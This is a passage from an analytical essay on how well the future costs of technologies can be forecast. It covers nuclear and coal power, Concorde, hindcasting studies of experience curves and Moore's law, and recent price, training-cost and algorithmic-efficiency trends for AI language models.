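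Defenders of the nuclear industry have argued that Strauss meant fusion, which the commission was then researching in secret. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds no support for this in Strauss's papers. A few days after the speech, a radio interviewer asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. Strauss replied that cheap power might be close at hand, and compared it to water, which was then also too cheap to meter. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

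Von Neumann, who by then also sat on the commission, made a similar forecast a year later in *Can we survive technology?* (1955). He thought that reactors were close to competing with coal and oil in the United States, and he expected a decade of large-scale industrial effort to improve their economics greatly. Reactors still used their heat to make steam, and he compared this to the first cars, which had looked like horse-drawn buggies. With better methods, he wrote, "a few decades hence energy may be free – just like the unmetered air" (as quoted in Fabius Maximus, *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century*, 2018). His forecast was hedged, but it used the history of the car to predict a fall in cost that never came.

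People who sold electricity were much less hopeful. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea of unmetered power "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel is a fifth of the bill, free fuel lowers the bill by only a fifth, because the customer still has to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called the phrase a "delusion". These critics were right, and their argument required no knowledge of nuclear physics.

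Reactors themselves then became more expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the construction costs of 107 American plants, excluding interest. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of building a kilowatt of capacity rose by about 115 percent, whereas industry guidelines had assumed it would fall by about 6 percent. Costs also rose within each of the four standard reactor designs that American companies had built most often, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

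Eash-Gates and colleagues traced 72 percent of the increase in nuclear plant costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings on the site. Safety rules kept changing, so companies had to revise designs and redo work during construction. But safety rules caused only part of the rise in the cost of the containment building (the thick shell around the reactor), which more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. In recent projects, workers did as little as a thirteenth of the work per hour that the industry had expected. Costs were also rising more than a decade before the accident at Three Mile Island led to much stricter rules. ANS's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that found an increase of 15 to 20 percent in the year to March 1968.

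Some other countries have done better than the United States. Reactor costs fell in France when the same company built several plants of the same model, and they stayed stable in Japan between 1980 and 2011. Reactors cost different amounts in different places, as the Model T did in Canada. Factories can repeat the same steps under the same conditions, but the builders of an American reactor faced a new site, a new workforce and often new rules.

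Forecasts of nuclear costs were still too low half a century after Strauss's speech. *Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (Schlissel and Biewald, 2008) reports that in 2000–02 industry and government expected new plants to cost $1,200 to $1,500 per kilowatt. By 2008 companies were estimating $5,500 to $8,100. The later range includes financing and expected price rises, which the earlier one left out, but these can hardly account for the whole difference. The two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, compared with an initial estimate of $14 billion.

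Reactor costs surprised forecasters by rising. That surprise is consistent with the argument about AI, but if nobody can foresee how a breakthrough will affect costs, we cannot assume that it will lower them.

### Electricity from coal

The cost of generating a kilowatt-hour from coal in the United States fell by 90 percent between 1902 and 1970, from about 30 cents to about 3 cents in 2006 dollars. By 2006 it had risen by 57 percent, to nearly 5 cents. These figures come from the coal study by McNerney and colleagues, which covers 1882 to 2006.

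The fuel part of the cost follows a simple formula:

fuel cost per kilowatt-hour = (price of coal + cost of transport) ÷ (energy in the coal × efficiency of the plant)

The coal and transport figures are in dollars per ton, and the energy figure is in kilowatt-hours of heat per ton. Efficiency is the share of that heat the plant turns into electricity.

Efficiency improvements produced more than half of the savings up to 1970. The earliest plants converted less than 3 percent of the coal's energy into electricity, and by the 1960s the average plant converted about 33 percent. Engineers achieved this through many gradual changes rather than a single invention. They raised temperatures and pressures as better alloys became available, and they improved boilers and turbines.

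A power plant's efficiency can never exceed 100 percent, and thermodynamics limits current steam plants to about 46 percent. Losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment bring actual efficiency down to about 33 percent. The average efficiency of American plants has barely improved since the 1960s. Raising it from 33 to 43 percent would cut the fuel cost by 23 percent. Fuel makes up about half the cost of the electricity, so the total would fall by only about a tenth.

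The price of coal has gone up and down for 130 years without any clear trend. McNerney and his colleagues explain this by distinguishing technologies, whose costs can keep falling as knowledge improves, from traded commodities such as coal. If everyone expected the price of coal to rise a lot, traders would buy and store it now, which would raise the price at once, so long, predictable trends are unlikely. However cheap power stations become, their electricity will cost at least as much as the coal they burn, and that minimum will rise and fall with the price of coal.

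The rise after 1970 had other causes. Coal prices jumped after the oil embargo of 1973, and new laws required equipment to control pollution. A cleaner power station is in some ways a better product, so part of the increase paid for higher quality. Adjusting for quality, which makes cars look cheaper over time, would also make coal power look less expensive, but this study does not include that adjustment.

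### Supersonic flight

Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the time of a Boeing 747, and Kline and Rosenberg called it a brilliant engineering achievement and a costly commercial failure. Its fuel cost per passenger was probably around four times that of a 747, because the two aircraft burned roughly similar amounts of fuel on a crossing but Concorde had about 100 seats and a 747 about 400. Kline and Rosenberg's figure of 15 or more times looks too high. Either way, few people would pay several hundred dollars extra to save a few hours.

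Supersonic flight was expensive partly because an aircraft meets much more drag when it flies faster than sound. Designers could not avoid this drag by making the aircraft smaller, since it still had to carry passengers. Many countries also banned supersonic flights over land because of the noise, which left few profitable routes.

Concorde's small market then prevented the savings that come with higher production. The manufacturers built only 20, counting prototypes, which is just over four doublings of total output, compared with nearly 24 for Ford's 15 million Model Ts. Ford could start a cycle of price cuts and growing sales because many thousands of buyers could already afford his first cars, whereas Concorde never became cheap enough for such a cycle to begin.

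Airlines did make ordinary flights much cheaper over the same decades. Passengers turned out to value low fares more than speed, though an observer in the 1950s could easily have expected flights to keep getting faster and the fastest ones to keep getting cheaper.

### Three successes are not a sample

The car, the computer and the chip show that costs can fall a long way after a breakthrough, but they don't show how often this happens, because people chose these examples for how they turned out. This is a selection effect. Among a thousand breakthroughs from the past two centuries, it would be easy to find three famous examples whether costs had collapsed after 900 of them or only ten. The counterexamples were also chosen for their outcomes, so setting three failures against three successes does not mean that the chance of a collapse is one half.

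Existing collections of cases don't solve the problem. Kline and Rosenberg say that the overwhelming majority of patented inventions never reached the market, but most patents cover changes too small to call breakthroughs. They also mention a survey of more than 1,000 innovations, but all of them were successful. Magee's list of more than 40 technologies that improved exponentially has a similar bias, because people rarely keep decades of data on a product that failed.

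A useful sample would have to start from a list made before the results were known. A researcher could, for instance, list every new technology that science magazines described as a breakthrough in 1950. The researcher would then set a test, such as a tenfold fall in the inflation-adjusted price per unit of function within thirty years, and apply it to every item on the list, including those that never went on sale. The list would need to be long. If 6 out of 30 technologies passed, the best estimate of the share that pass would be 20 percent, but the true share could easily be anywhere from 8 to 39 percent.

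The result would also depend on when the count ended. In 1986 Kline and Rosenberg used solar power as an example of an attractive technology that was still about ten times too expensive to be widely used. Solar panels have since become far more than ten times cheaper, so a count that ended in 1986 would have classed solar power as a failure.

Nobody seems to have published a count of this kind. Until someone does, forecasters can learn more by asking how much of a product's cost goes on fuel or raw materials, whether a factory can make it in large numbers, and whether it still works when it is smaller. The president of the Cleveland electricity company needed only the first of these questions to see why nuclear power would not be free.

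## How accurately can a technology's future cost be forecast?

Questions like these can help forecasters judge whether a cost will fall, but not how fast. To estimate the rate, they usually extend the past trend. Researchers test this method by hindcasting. They choose a past year, make a forecast using only data up to that year, and compare it with what happened.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

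Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran what they described as the first statistically rigorous test of this kind. They gathered yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and many industrial chemicals, with records of 10 to 39 years. They compared six formulas:

| Formula | What the cost depends on |
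|---|---|
| Generalised Moore's law | The date |
| Wright's law | Cumulative production |
| Wright's law with a delay | Cumulative production one year earlier |
| Goddard | Production in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative production and production in the current year |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and the date |

The formulas reflect different ideas about why costs fall. Wright's law fits the view that people learn by making the product. Goddard thought that only the scale of current production mattered.

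For every technology and every possible starting year, Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula to the earlier data and forecast the cost in each later year. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of twice the true cost counted as the same size of error as a forecast of half the true cost.

Nordhaus's formula matched past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that it was dropped from the comparison. A formula with more variables can fit accidents in the old data that never recur. The other five performed much alike. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law just behind, and the gap between them was wider for distant years. Goddard's formula, which uses only current scale, did worst over short periods, so past output seems to matter too. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so the choice of formula mattered little.

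Errors grew quickly with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to predict that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way. They predicted 2 cents for 2030, with a typical error of a factor of about five.

Wright's law won so narrowly because production nearly always grew at a roughly steady percentage rate. The two laws are equivalent under steady growth, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If the logarithm of cost falls by s each year and the logarithm of cumulative production rises by g, the exponent in Wright's law must be b = s/g. Solar panels fit this relation closely. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) report in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the logarithm of cost fell by 0.121 a year and that of cumulative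 production rose by 0.318, which makes b 0.381. Their direct estimate was 0.380, which means that cost fell by 23 percent with each doubling of cumulative production.

Lafond and colleagues also ran a hindcast of their own on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law an advantage that no real forecaster has, by supplying the true production figures for the years they were forecasting. It still did only slightly better than Moore's law. Cumulative production rarely changes course, because each year's output joins a much larger total. They derived an approximate rule for this:

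variance of growth in cumulative production ≈ variance of growth in yearly production × tanh(g/2)

The tanh term is close to g/2 when g is small. If production grows by about 10 percent a year, the multiplier is about 0.05, and growth in cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as growth in yearly output. A series this smooth is hard to distinguish from the passage of time.

### Experience or the passage of time?

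Which of the two laws is right matters to a government that wants to make a technology cheaper. Buying more of the product can speed up the fall in costs if they fall with experience, but not if they fall with time alone. Ordinary sales figures aren't enough to tell which law is right, partly because people also buy more when a price falls.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied this question in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, using American arms production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the war required, mostly regardless of price, and their orders rose steeply and then dropped. Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut back sharply by the following spring. The hours of work per car kept falling almost throughout. If costs depended only on the current scale of production, as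 Goddard thought, the hours should have risen when production fell.

The three researchers estimated an equation of this form:

change in log cost = α + β · (change in log cumulative production)

Here α is the monthly change that comes with time alone, and β is the effect of experience. They applied it to three sets of wartime records:

| Records | Fall in cost per doubling of production | Share of the total fall due to time |
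|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per ship, aircraft or vehicle (152 series) | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Prices in War Department contracts | 7% | 54% |

They concluded that experience and time mattered about equally. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because experience did not have a statistically significant effect on them, and the estimated effect vanished when each branch of the army had its own time trend. The results also depend on how much each factory had produced before the records began, although no plausible assumption raised the share due to time above about 70 percent. "Time" in this equation covers all influences other than experience with the product itself, including advances borrowed from other industries. Wartime factories also mostly repeated fixed designs, whereas chips and solar panels change from one generation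 to the next.

These results weaken the earlier point about transistors and hearing aids. A forecaster who badly underestimates demand will still overestimate the future cost, but probably by less than Wright's law alone implies.

### How large an error to expect

A forecast is much more useful with a reliable estimate of its error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out such an estimate for the generalised Moore's law. Their model has four steps:

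1. Take the logarithm of the cost in each year t and call it y(t). A constant percentage fall now becomes a straight line.
2. Assume that y changes each year by a fixed amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n. So y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t). The typical size of the shocks is K, the yearly volatility.
3. Estimate the drift as the average yearly change over the past m years.
4. To forecast τ years ahead, start from today's value of y and add τ times the estimated drift.

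Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. It differs from a trend line through past costs because a shock changes the cost permanently. Suppose a shortage of silicon makes solar panels 20 percent more expensive this year. Someone using a trend line expects the price to return to the line, while someone using a random walk expects next year's fall to start from the higher price. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

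The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive in each of the next τ years. Each has a variance of K², and variances of independent shocks add up, so together they contribute K²τ. The estimated drift will also be slightly wrong. An average of m noisy yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake in each of the τ years, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives

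expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

For forecasts shorter than the record, new shocks are the larger problem. Once τ exceeds m, the error in the drift takes over.

For example, a technology whose log cost falls by 0.1 a year gets just under 10 percent cheaper each year. This example assumes a K of 0.1, which is about the value on Farmer and Lafond's fitted line for this rate of progress. They found that faster-improving technologies are also more volatile. The central forecast for the technology's cost after 20 years is e^(−2), or about 14 percent, of today's cost. The next table shows the forecast error with a long record and with a short one.

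| | 20 years of data | 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks, K²τ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error in the drift, K²τ²/m | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected squared error | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| One standard deviation | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| The same as a factor | 1.9 either way | 2.7 either way |
| Range, as a share of today's cost | 7% to 25% | 5% to 37% |

The true cost should fall inside the range about two times in three. With the short record, four fifths of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the drift, which is the average rate at which the cost changes.

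Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of prices. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks tend to come in runs, with one unusually good year following another. When they added this to the model, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well. In the worked example, their correction widens the factor from 1.9 to about 2.4 with the long record, and from 2.7 to about 3.7 with the short one.

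They chose the strength of this correction to fit the errors, so the good match is partly a result of that choice. The effect appeared much weaker in the individual price records. In forecasts of more than 11 years, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted, although there were fewer of these forecasts to judge by.

Errors of this size matter a great deal to an investor choosing between two similar products, but they are small enough that a forecast can still indicate whether a cost is likely to rise or fall. In the example, even with the short record and the wider error, the cost has about a 94 percent chance of being lower in 20 years than it is today. A forecaster can make this estimate without knowing which inventions will lower the cost.

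### Experts against formulas

Planners more often use expert elicitation, in which researchers interview specialists and ask for a best guess and a range for a future cost. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared such forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws, using the actual costs in 2019. The ranges from the two laws contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were generally closer to it. The experts were overconfident and gave ranges that were too narrow.

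Both methods underestimated the fall in costs in almost every case. Meng and colleagues thought this was probably because government policies and social and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither past data nor expert opinion had captured. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre involved in the work, adds that no forecast looked more than ten years ahead. The researchers warned against concluding that formulas are always more accurate than experts, since six related technologies over one decade are a small sample.

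In the best-known failure of official cost projections, solar power became cheaper much faster than projected. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections from the computer models that inform climate policy. The average projected fall in the cost of building solar power systems was 2.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2020, and every projection was below 6 percent. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year, which amounts to 80 percent over ten years, compared with 23 percent at the average projected rate.

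Many of these models already included Wright's law, but their builders had also set a floor on the cost. They did so because the models calculate the cheapest energy system, often assuming that future prices are known perfectly, and without limits the results would show solar plants being built faster than anyone could build them. Solar costs then fell below one floor after another. Modellers call their results projections rather than forecasts because each depends on assumptions about policy, but the costs they assumed were all too high.

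Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on solar power, wind power and batteries, and most of the later costs fell within its 95 percent ranges. This test was easier than real forecasting because they used the actual number of installations after each forecast date, whereas someone in 2010 would also have had to foresee the solar boom. They also mention a 2010 forecast based on Wright's law that came much closer to the 2020 cost of solar power than any of the official projections. That is stronger evidence because the forecaster could not have known the result, though it is only one case.

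Forecasts for batteries missed by even more. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which together put battery packs at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The paper's own forecast for 2050 is $27, from an experience curve on which the price falls 28 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. Falling from $100 to $27 would take four doublings, or about six years if production kept growing at its recent rate of 60 percent a year, so the forecast must assume that growth will slow sharply.

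Experts do learn from overestimating costs. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, specialists surveyed in 2020 expected wind power in 2050 to cost half as much as another group had predicted in 2015. But *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 survey of published figures, reports that many cost projections for solar panels and batteries are still too high.

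Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Some of the forecasters had a stake in the result, and forecasters also tend to copy one another. Past prices were a better guide in this case because they were already rising.

### When the trend breaks

Any method that extends a trend will fail when the trend changes. Farmer and Lafond's data include several such changes, but they concluded that these were too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. That is true on average across their 53 technologies, but a single forecast can fail badly, as semiconductors show.

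In their data, the log cost of a transistor fell by 0.5 a year, with a K of 0.24. A forecaster who applied these figures in 2012, with 20 years of data, would have made a central forecast that transistors would be about 1,100 times cheaper by 2026. Even with the wider error, the forecast chance of no fall would have been less than one in 100,000. Yet for most buyers the cost has been roughly flat since about 2012. A more cautious forecaster, using Intel's figure of a 17 percent fall a year, would still have expected transistors to become about 14 times cheaper. The hindcast could not have revealed this failure, because its transistor prices apparently came from Moore's 2006 article.

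The number of transistors on a chip was easier to predict. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014. All the transistor counts for 2014 to 2018 fell inside the predicted range.

Trends can also speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) found that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but has fallen more steeply per doubling since about 2010. It predicts that the cost will drop from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040 if the weight of cargo launched keeps growing by 13.3 percent a year. In 2009, before the faster progress began, the same method would have predicted a much higher cost.

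### Which technologies have records?

The published error rates come from a selected group of technologies. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They made this selection using the whole record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Dropping them may not have made the formula look better, because a random walk can drift upward and would have predicted rising nuclear costs. But the tested accuracy applies to technologies already known to be improving. Way and colleagues say that the vast majority of technologies are not in this group and that their inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant.

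The selection began earlier, when researchers chose what to record. Lafond and colleagues admit that their data come from experience curves that others had already published, so the sample is probably biased. The main hindcasts also use nearly the same database, and J. Doyne Farmer co-wrote all of them. The studies are careful, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if separate teams had used separate data.

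The argument about breakthroughs concerns new technologies, which have no price record. With so few years of data, the formula shows that error in the drift outweighs all other sources of error. Forecasters then have to use the rate of progress of similar technologies or rely on experts.

*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a way to combine the two. Researchers ask experts to rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each site, because experts judge these better than future costs. They then look up how fast costs fell for earlier technologies with similar ratings. In a check on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the predicted ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 percent of the actual costs. This result is promising and fits the theory that complex designs improve slowly. But the check covered only three technologies,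 and experts who rate solar panels today already know that they became cheap.

Even the correct learning rate may not be enough to forecast a technology's cost accurately. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) studied electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and found that forecasts differed widely depending on whose experience counted. Suppose costs fall by 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles. The world has built 16 units, one of them in your country, and your country now builds 15 more. If factories learn only from their own country's production, production has doubled four times and the cost falls by 59 percent. If everyone learns from everyone, production has slightly less than doubled and the cost falls by 19 percent. Early in a technology's life, nobody has enough data to know which assumption is right.

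Picking the technologies that will matter is harder still. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) found that few of the "breakthrough technologies" announced by the magazine *MIT Technology Review* had grown into large markets. Unlike most collections of cases, the magazine's list was made before anyone knew the results. However, the study measured sales rather than costs, so it can't show how often prices collapsed. It suggests that the magazine paid too much attention to new science. It argues that forecasters would do better to watch components that are already improving fast, such as chips and lasers, and ask which products they will soon make affordable.

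## How much cheaper has AI become, and did forecasters expect it?

Researchers have collected prices for AI language models going back only to 2021. Companies that run these models charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long.

"The cost of AI" can mean the price at fixed capability, which is what a user pays for a given level of performance, the training cost, which is what a developer pays to produce a new model, or total spending on AI. The price at fixed capability has fallen sharply while total spending has risen sharply, so a forecast of "the cost of AI" is unclear unless the forecaster specifies which cost.

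### The price of a given score

The research group Epoch AI takes a well-known model's score on a test and then looks for the cheapest model at each later date that scored at least as high. One of its tests, GPQA Diamond, consists of PhD-level science questions with four possible answers each. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, got 33 percent of them right, not far above the 25 percent that guessing would give. The price of matching that score fell like this:

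| Date | Cheapest model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold a year because it fits a trend line to all the prices instead of comparing only the first and last. Nearly all of the fall came in the first 14 months. After that the price hardly changed, although Phi 4 was much better than Gemini 1.5 Flash at almost the same price.

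How fast the price fell depends on the test. The next table compares GPT-4's price with the later cost of matching GPT-4 on each of four tests. MMLU is a set of exam questions from many subjects, HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes.

| Test | Lowest price | Date | Fall per year up to that date | Fall per year up to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
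| MMLU | $0.18 | February 2025 | 17-fold | 17-fold |
| GPQA Diamond | $0.12 | December 2024 | 27-fold | 21-fold |
| Chatbot Arena | $0.07 | October 2024 | 56-fold | 27-fold |
| HumanEval | $0.10 | July 2024 | 78-fold | 23-fold |

Much of the apparent difference between the tests comes from their end dates. A rate looks faster if it is measured only up to the day of the last price cut. Epoch AI's records show no cheaper qualifying model between those last cuts and February 2025, and the four rates are fairly close when all are measured up to February 2025.

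The rate of decline depends more on the level of performance. Epoch AI's rates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and the highest is for matching GPT-4o, a later and better model, on GPQA Diamond. That price fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. Epoch AI calculated the rate from four prices over seven months, so the yearly figure assumes that prices would have kept falling as fast for another five months. It cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

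### From tokens to tasks

A cheaper token doesn't always mean a cheaper answer. Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, so they may use many more tokens on the same question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore priced whole tests. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time, for prices between April 2024 and November 2025, and estimated this equation:

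log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where a point is harder to gain. As in the equation for car prices, the coefficient on time (here β₂) measures how the price changes over time when quality stays the same.

Researchers found that the price of achieving a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming. These rates are for models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two. The programming result is the least certain because it is based on only 21 prices, compared with 138 for GPQA Diamond, a science test.

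These rates are well below most of Epoch AI's. Gundlach and colleagues say this is because they counted the extra tokens, left out the earliest years, and had far more models for each test. Their rates are the better guide to what users pay for a finished task.

Developers can also make a task cheaper by getting models to use fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports an Epoch AI comparison on university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to solve about 27 percent of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low-effort setting matched that score with 5 million. But if GPT-5.2 cost three times as much per token, the total cost would have fallen only about threefold.

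### Hardware, competition and better methods

A price can fall because chips do more work per dollar, because sellers accept smaller profits, or because better methods need less computation. The three effects multiply:

fall in price = hardware gain × squeeze on profits × algorithmic progress

To separate the effects of algorithmic progress, hardware and competition, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which any company can download and run. Because many firms sell access to the same open model, its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The gap between the price trends for closed and open models is therefore a rough measure of competition's effect. They divided the open-model trend by the fall in hardware prices and got about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress. If the total fall is 5-fold to 10-fold a year, hardware and competition together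 account for a factor of 1.7 to 3.3.

Better methods were therefore the largest of the three, which is plausible at a time when most chip buyers no longer get cheaper transistors. There is also evidence of competition in other data. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* found that open models' prices fell more slowly and more evenly than prices overall, and suggested that cheap open models had forced down the prices of later closed ones. The threefold figure is uncertain, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

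The price of an AI ability also falls faster when the ability is new. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. GPT-4's price likewise fell steeply and then levelled off. A single yearly rate hides this difference, and anyone who applies the rate for a new ability to an old one will expect far too large a fall.

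List prices have fallen more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which is a fall of 47 and 36 percent a year respectively. These figures don't account for improvements in what the models in each tier can do.

### What the best models cost

Using the best model available has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending per run. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

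Training costs are harder to find because developers usually keep them secret. But in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that his colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's computing needs. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the figure may not hold for other companies.

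An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that is roughly $140 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so many of the far better models of 2026 may have cost little more.

The best models probably cost more than that. Replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post about Kaplan's figures, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models to exceed 10²⁶ operations. He supposes about 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0 and expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger successor. At the same rent, these would cost $420 million and $2 billion. These are an outsider's guesses. Nesov earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models but now thinks several of them used less than a third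 of that.

A developer also pays for thousands of experiments before the final run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If AI tools double the work that a company's researchers get done, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles its computing, progress doubles. More productive researchers are therefore a reason to buy more chips, and the research budget need not fall when a training run becomes cheaper. AI companies' staff has also grown, by estimates ranging from almost 100 percent to about 140 percent a year.

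Customers' spending has grown along with developers'. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he suggests that the price of computing may be rising, as one would expect if better methods increased each chip's usefulness faster than factories could increase the supply of chips. If so, hardware has for now stopped helping to lower AI prices.

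### How fast the methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in several ways, and the results differ widely, partly because they answer different questions.

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Their difficulty was that tests wear out. Once models score close to 100 percent, a test no longer separates them, and models from different years have often taken different tests. They therefore put models and tests on one scale with an S-shaped curve:

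score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty gets half the questions right. If an old model and a new one have no test in common, a third model that shares a test with each can link them. This puts every model on the same scale, so Ho and colleagues could compare how much computation models of equal ability had needed in different years. If the computation needed falls sixfold a year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years.

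Experiments on small models give a much lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year.

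Model size probably explains part of the gap, because many improvements help large models far more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10 percent in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. An earlier study by Gundlach and others traced a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 depended on scale. A figure like sixfold a year therefore describes the largest developers' gains, and a university laboratory that trains small models would gain much less.

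The most dramatic recent number concerns a different measure, pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The losses are all for the same body of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

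*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 of these models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It fits two straight lines to loss over time, meeting in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. If loss is calculated with natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose by about 2 percent a year before that date and 17 percent a year after it.

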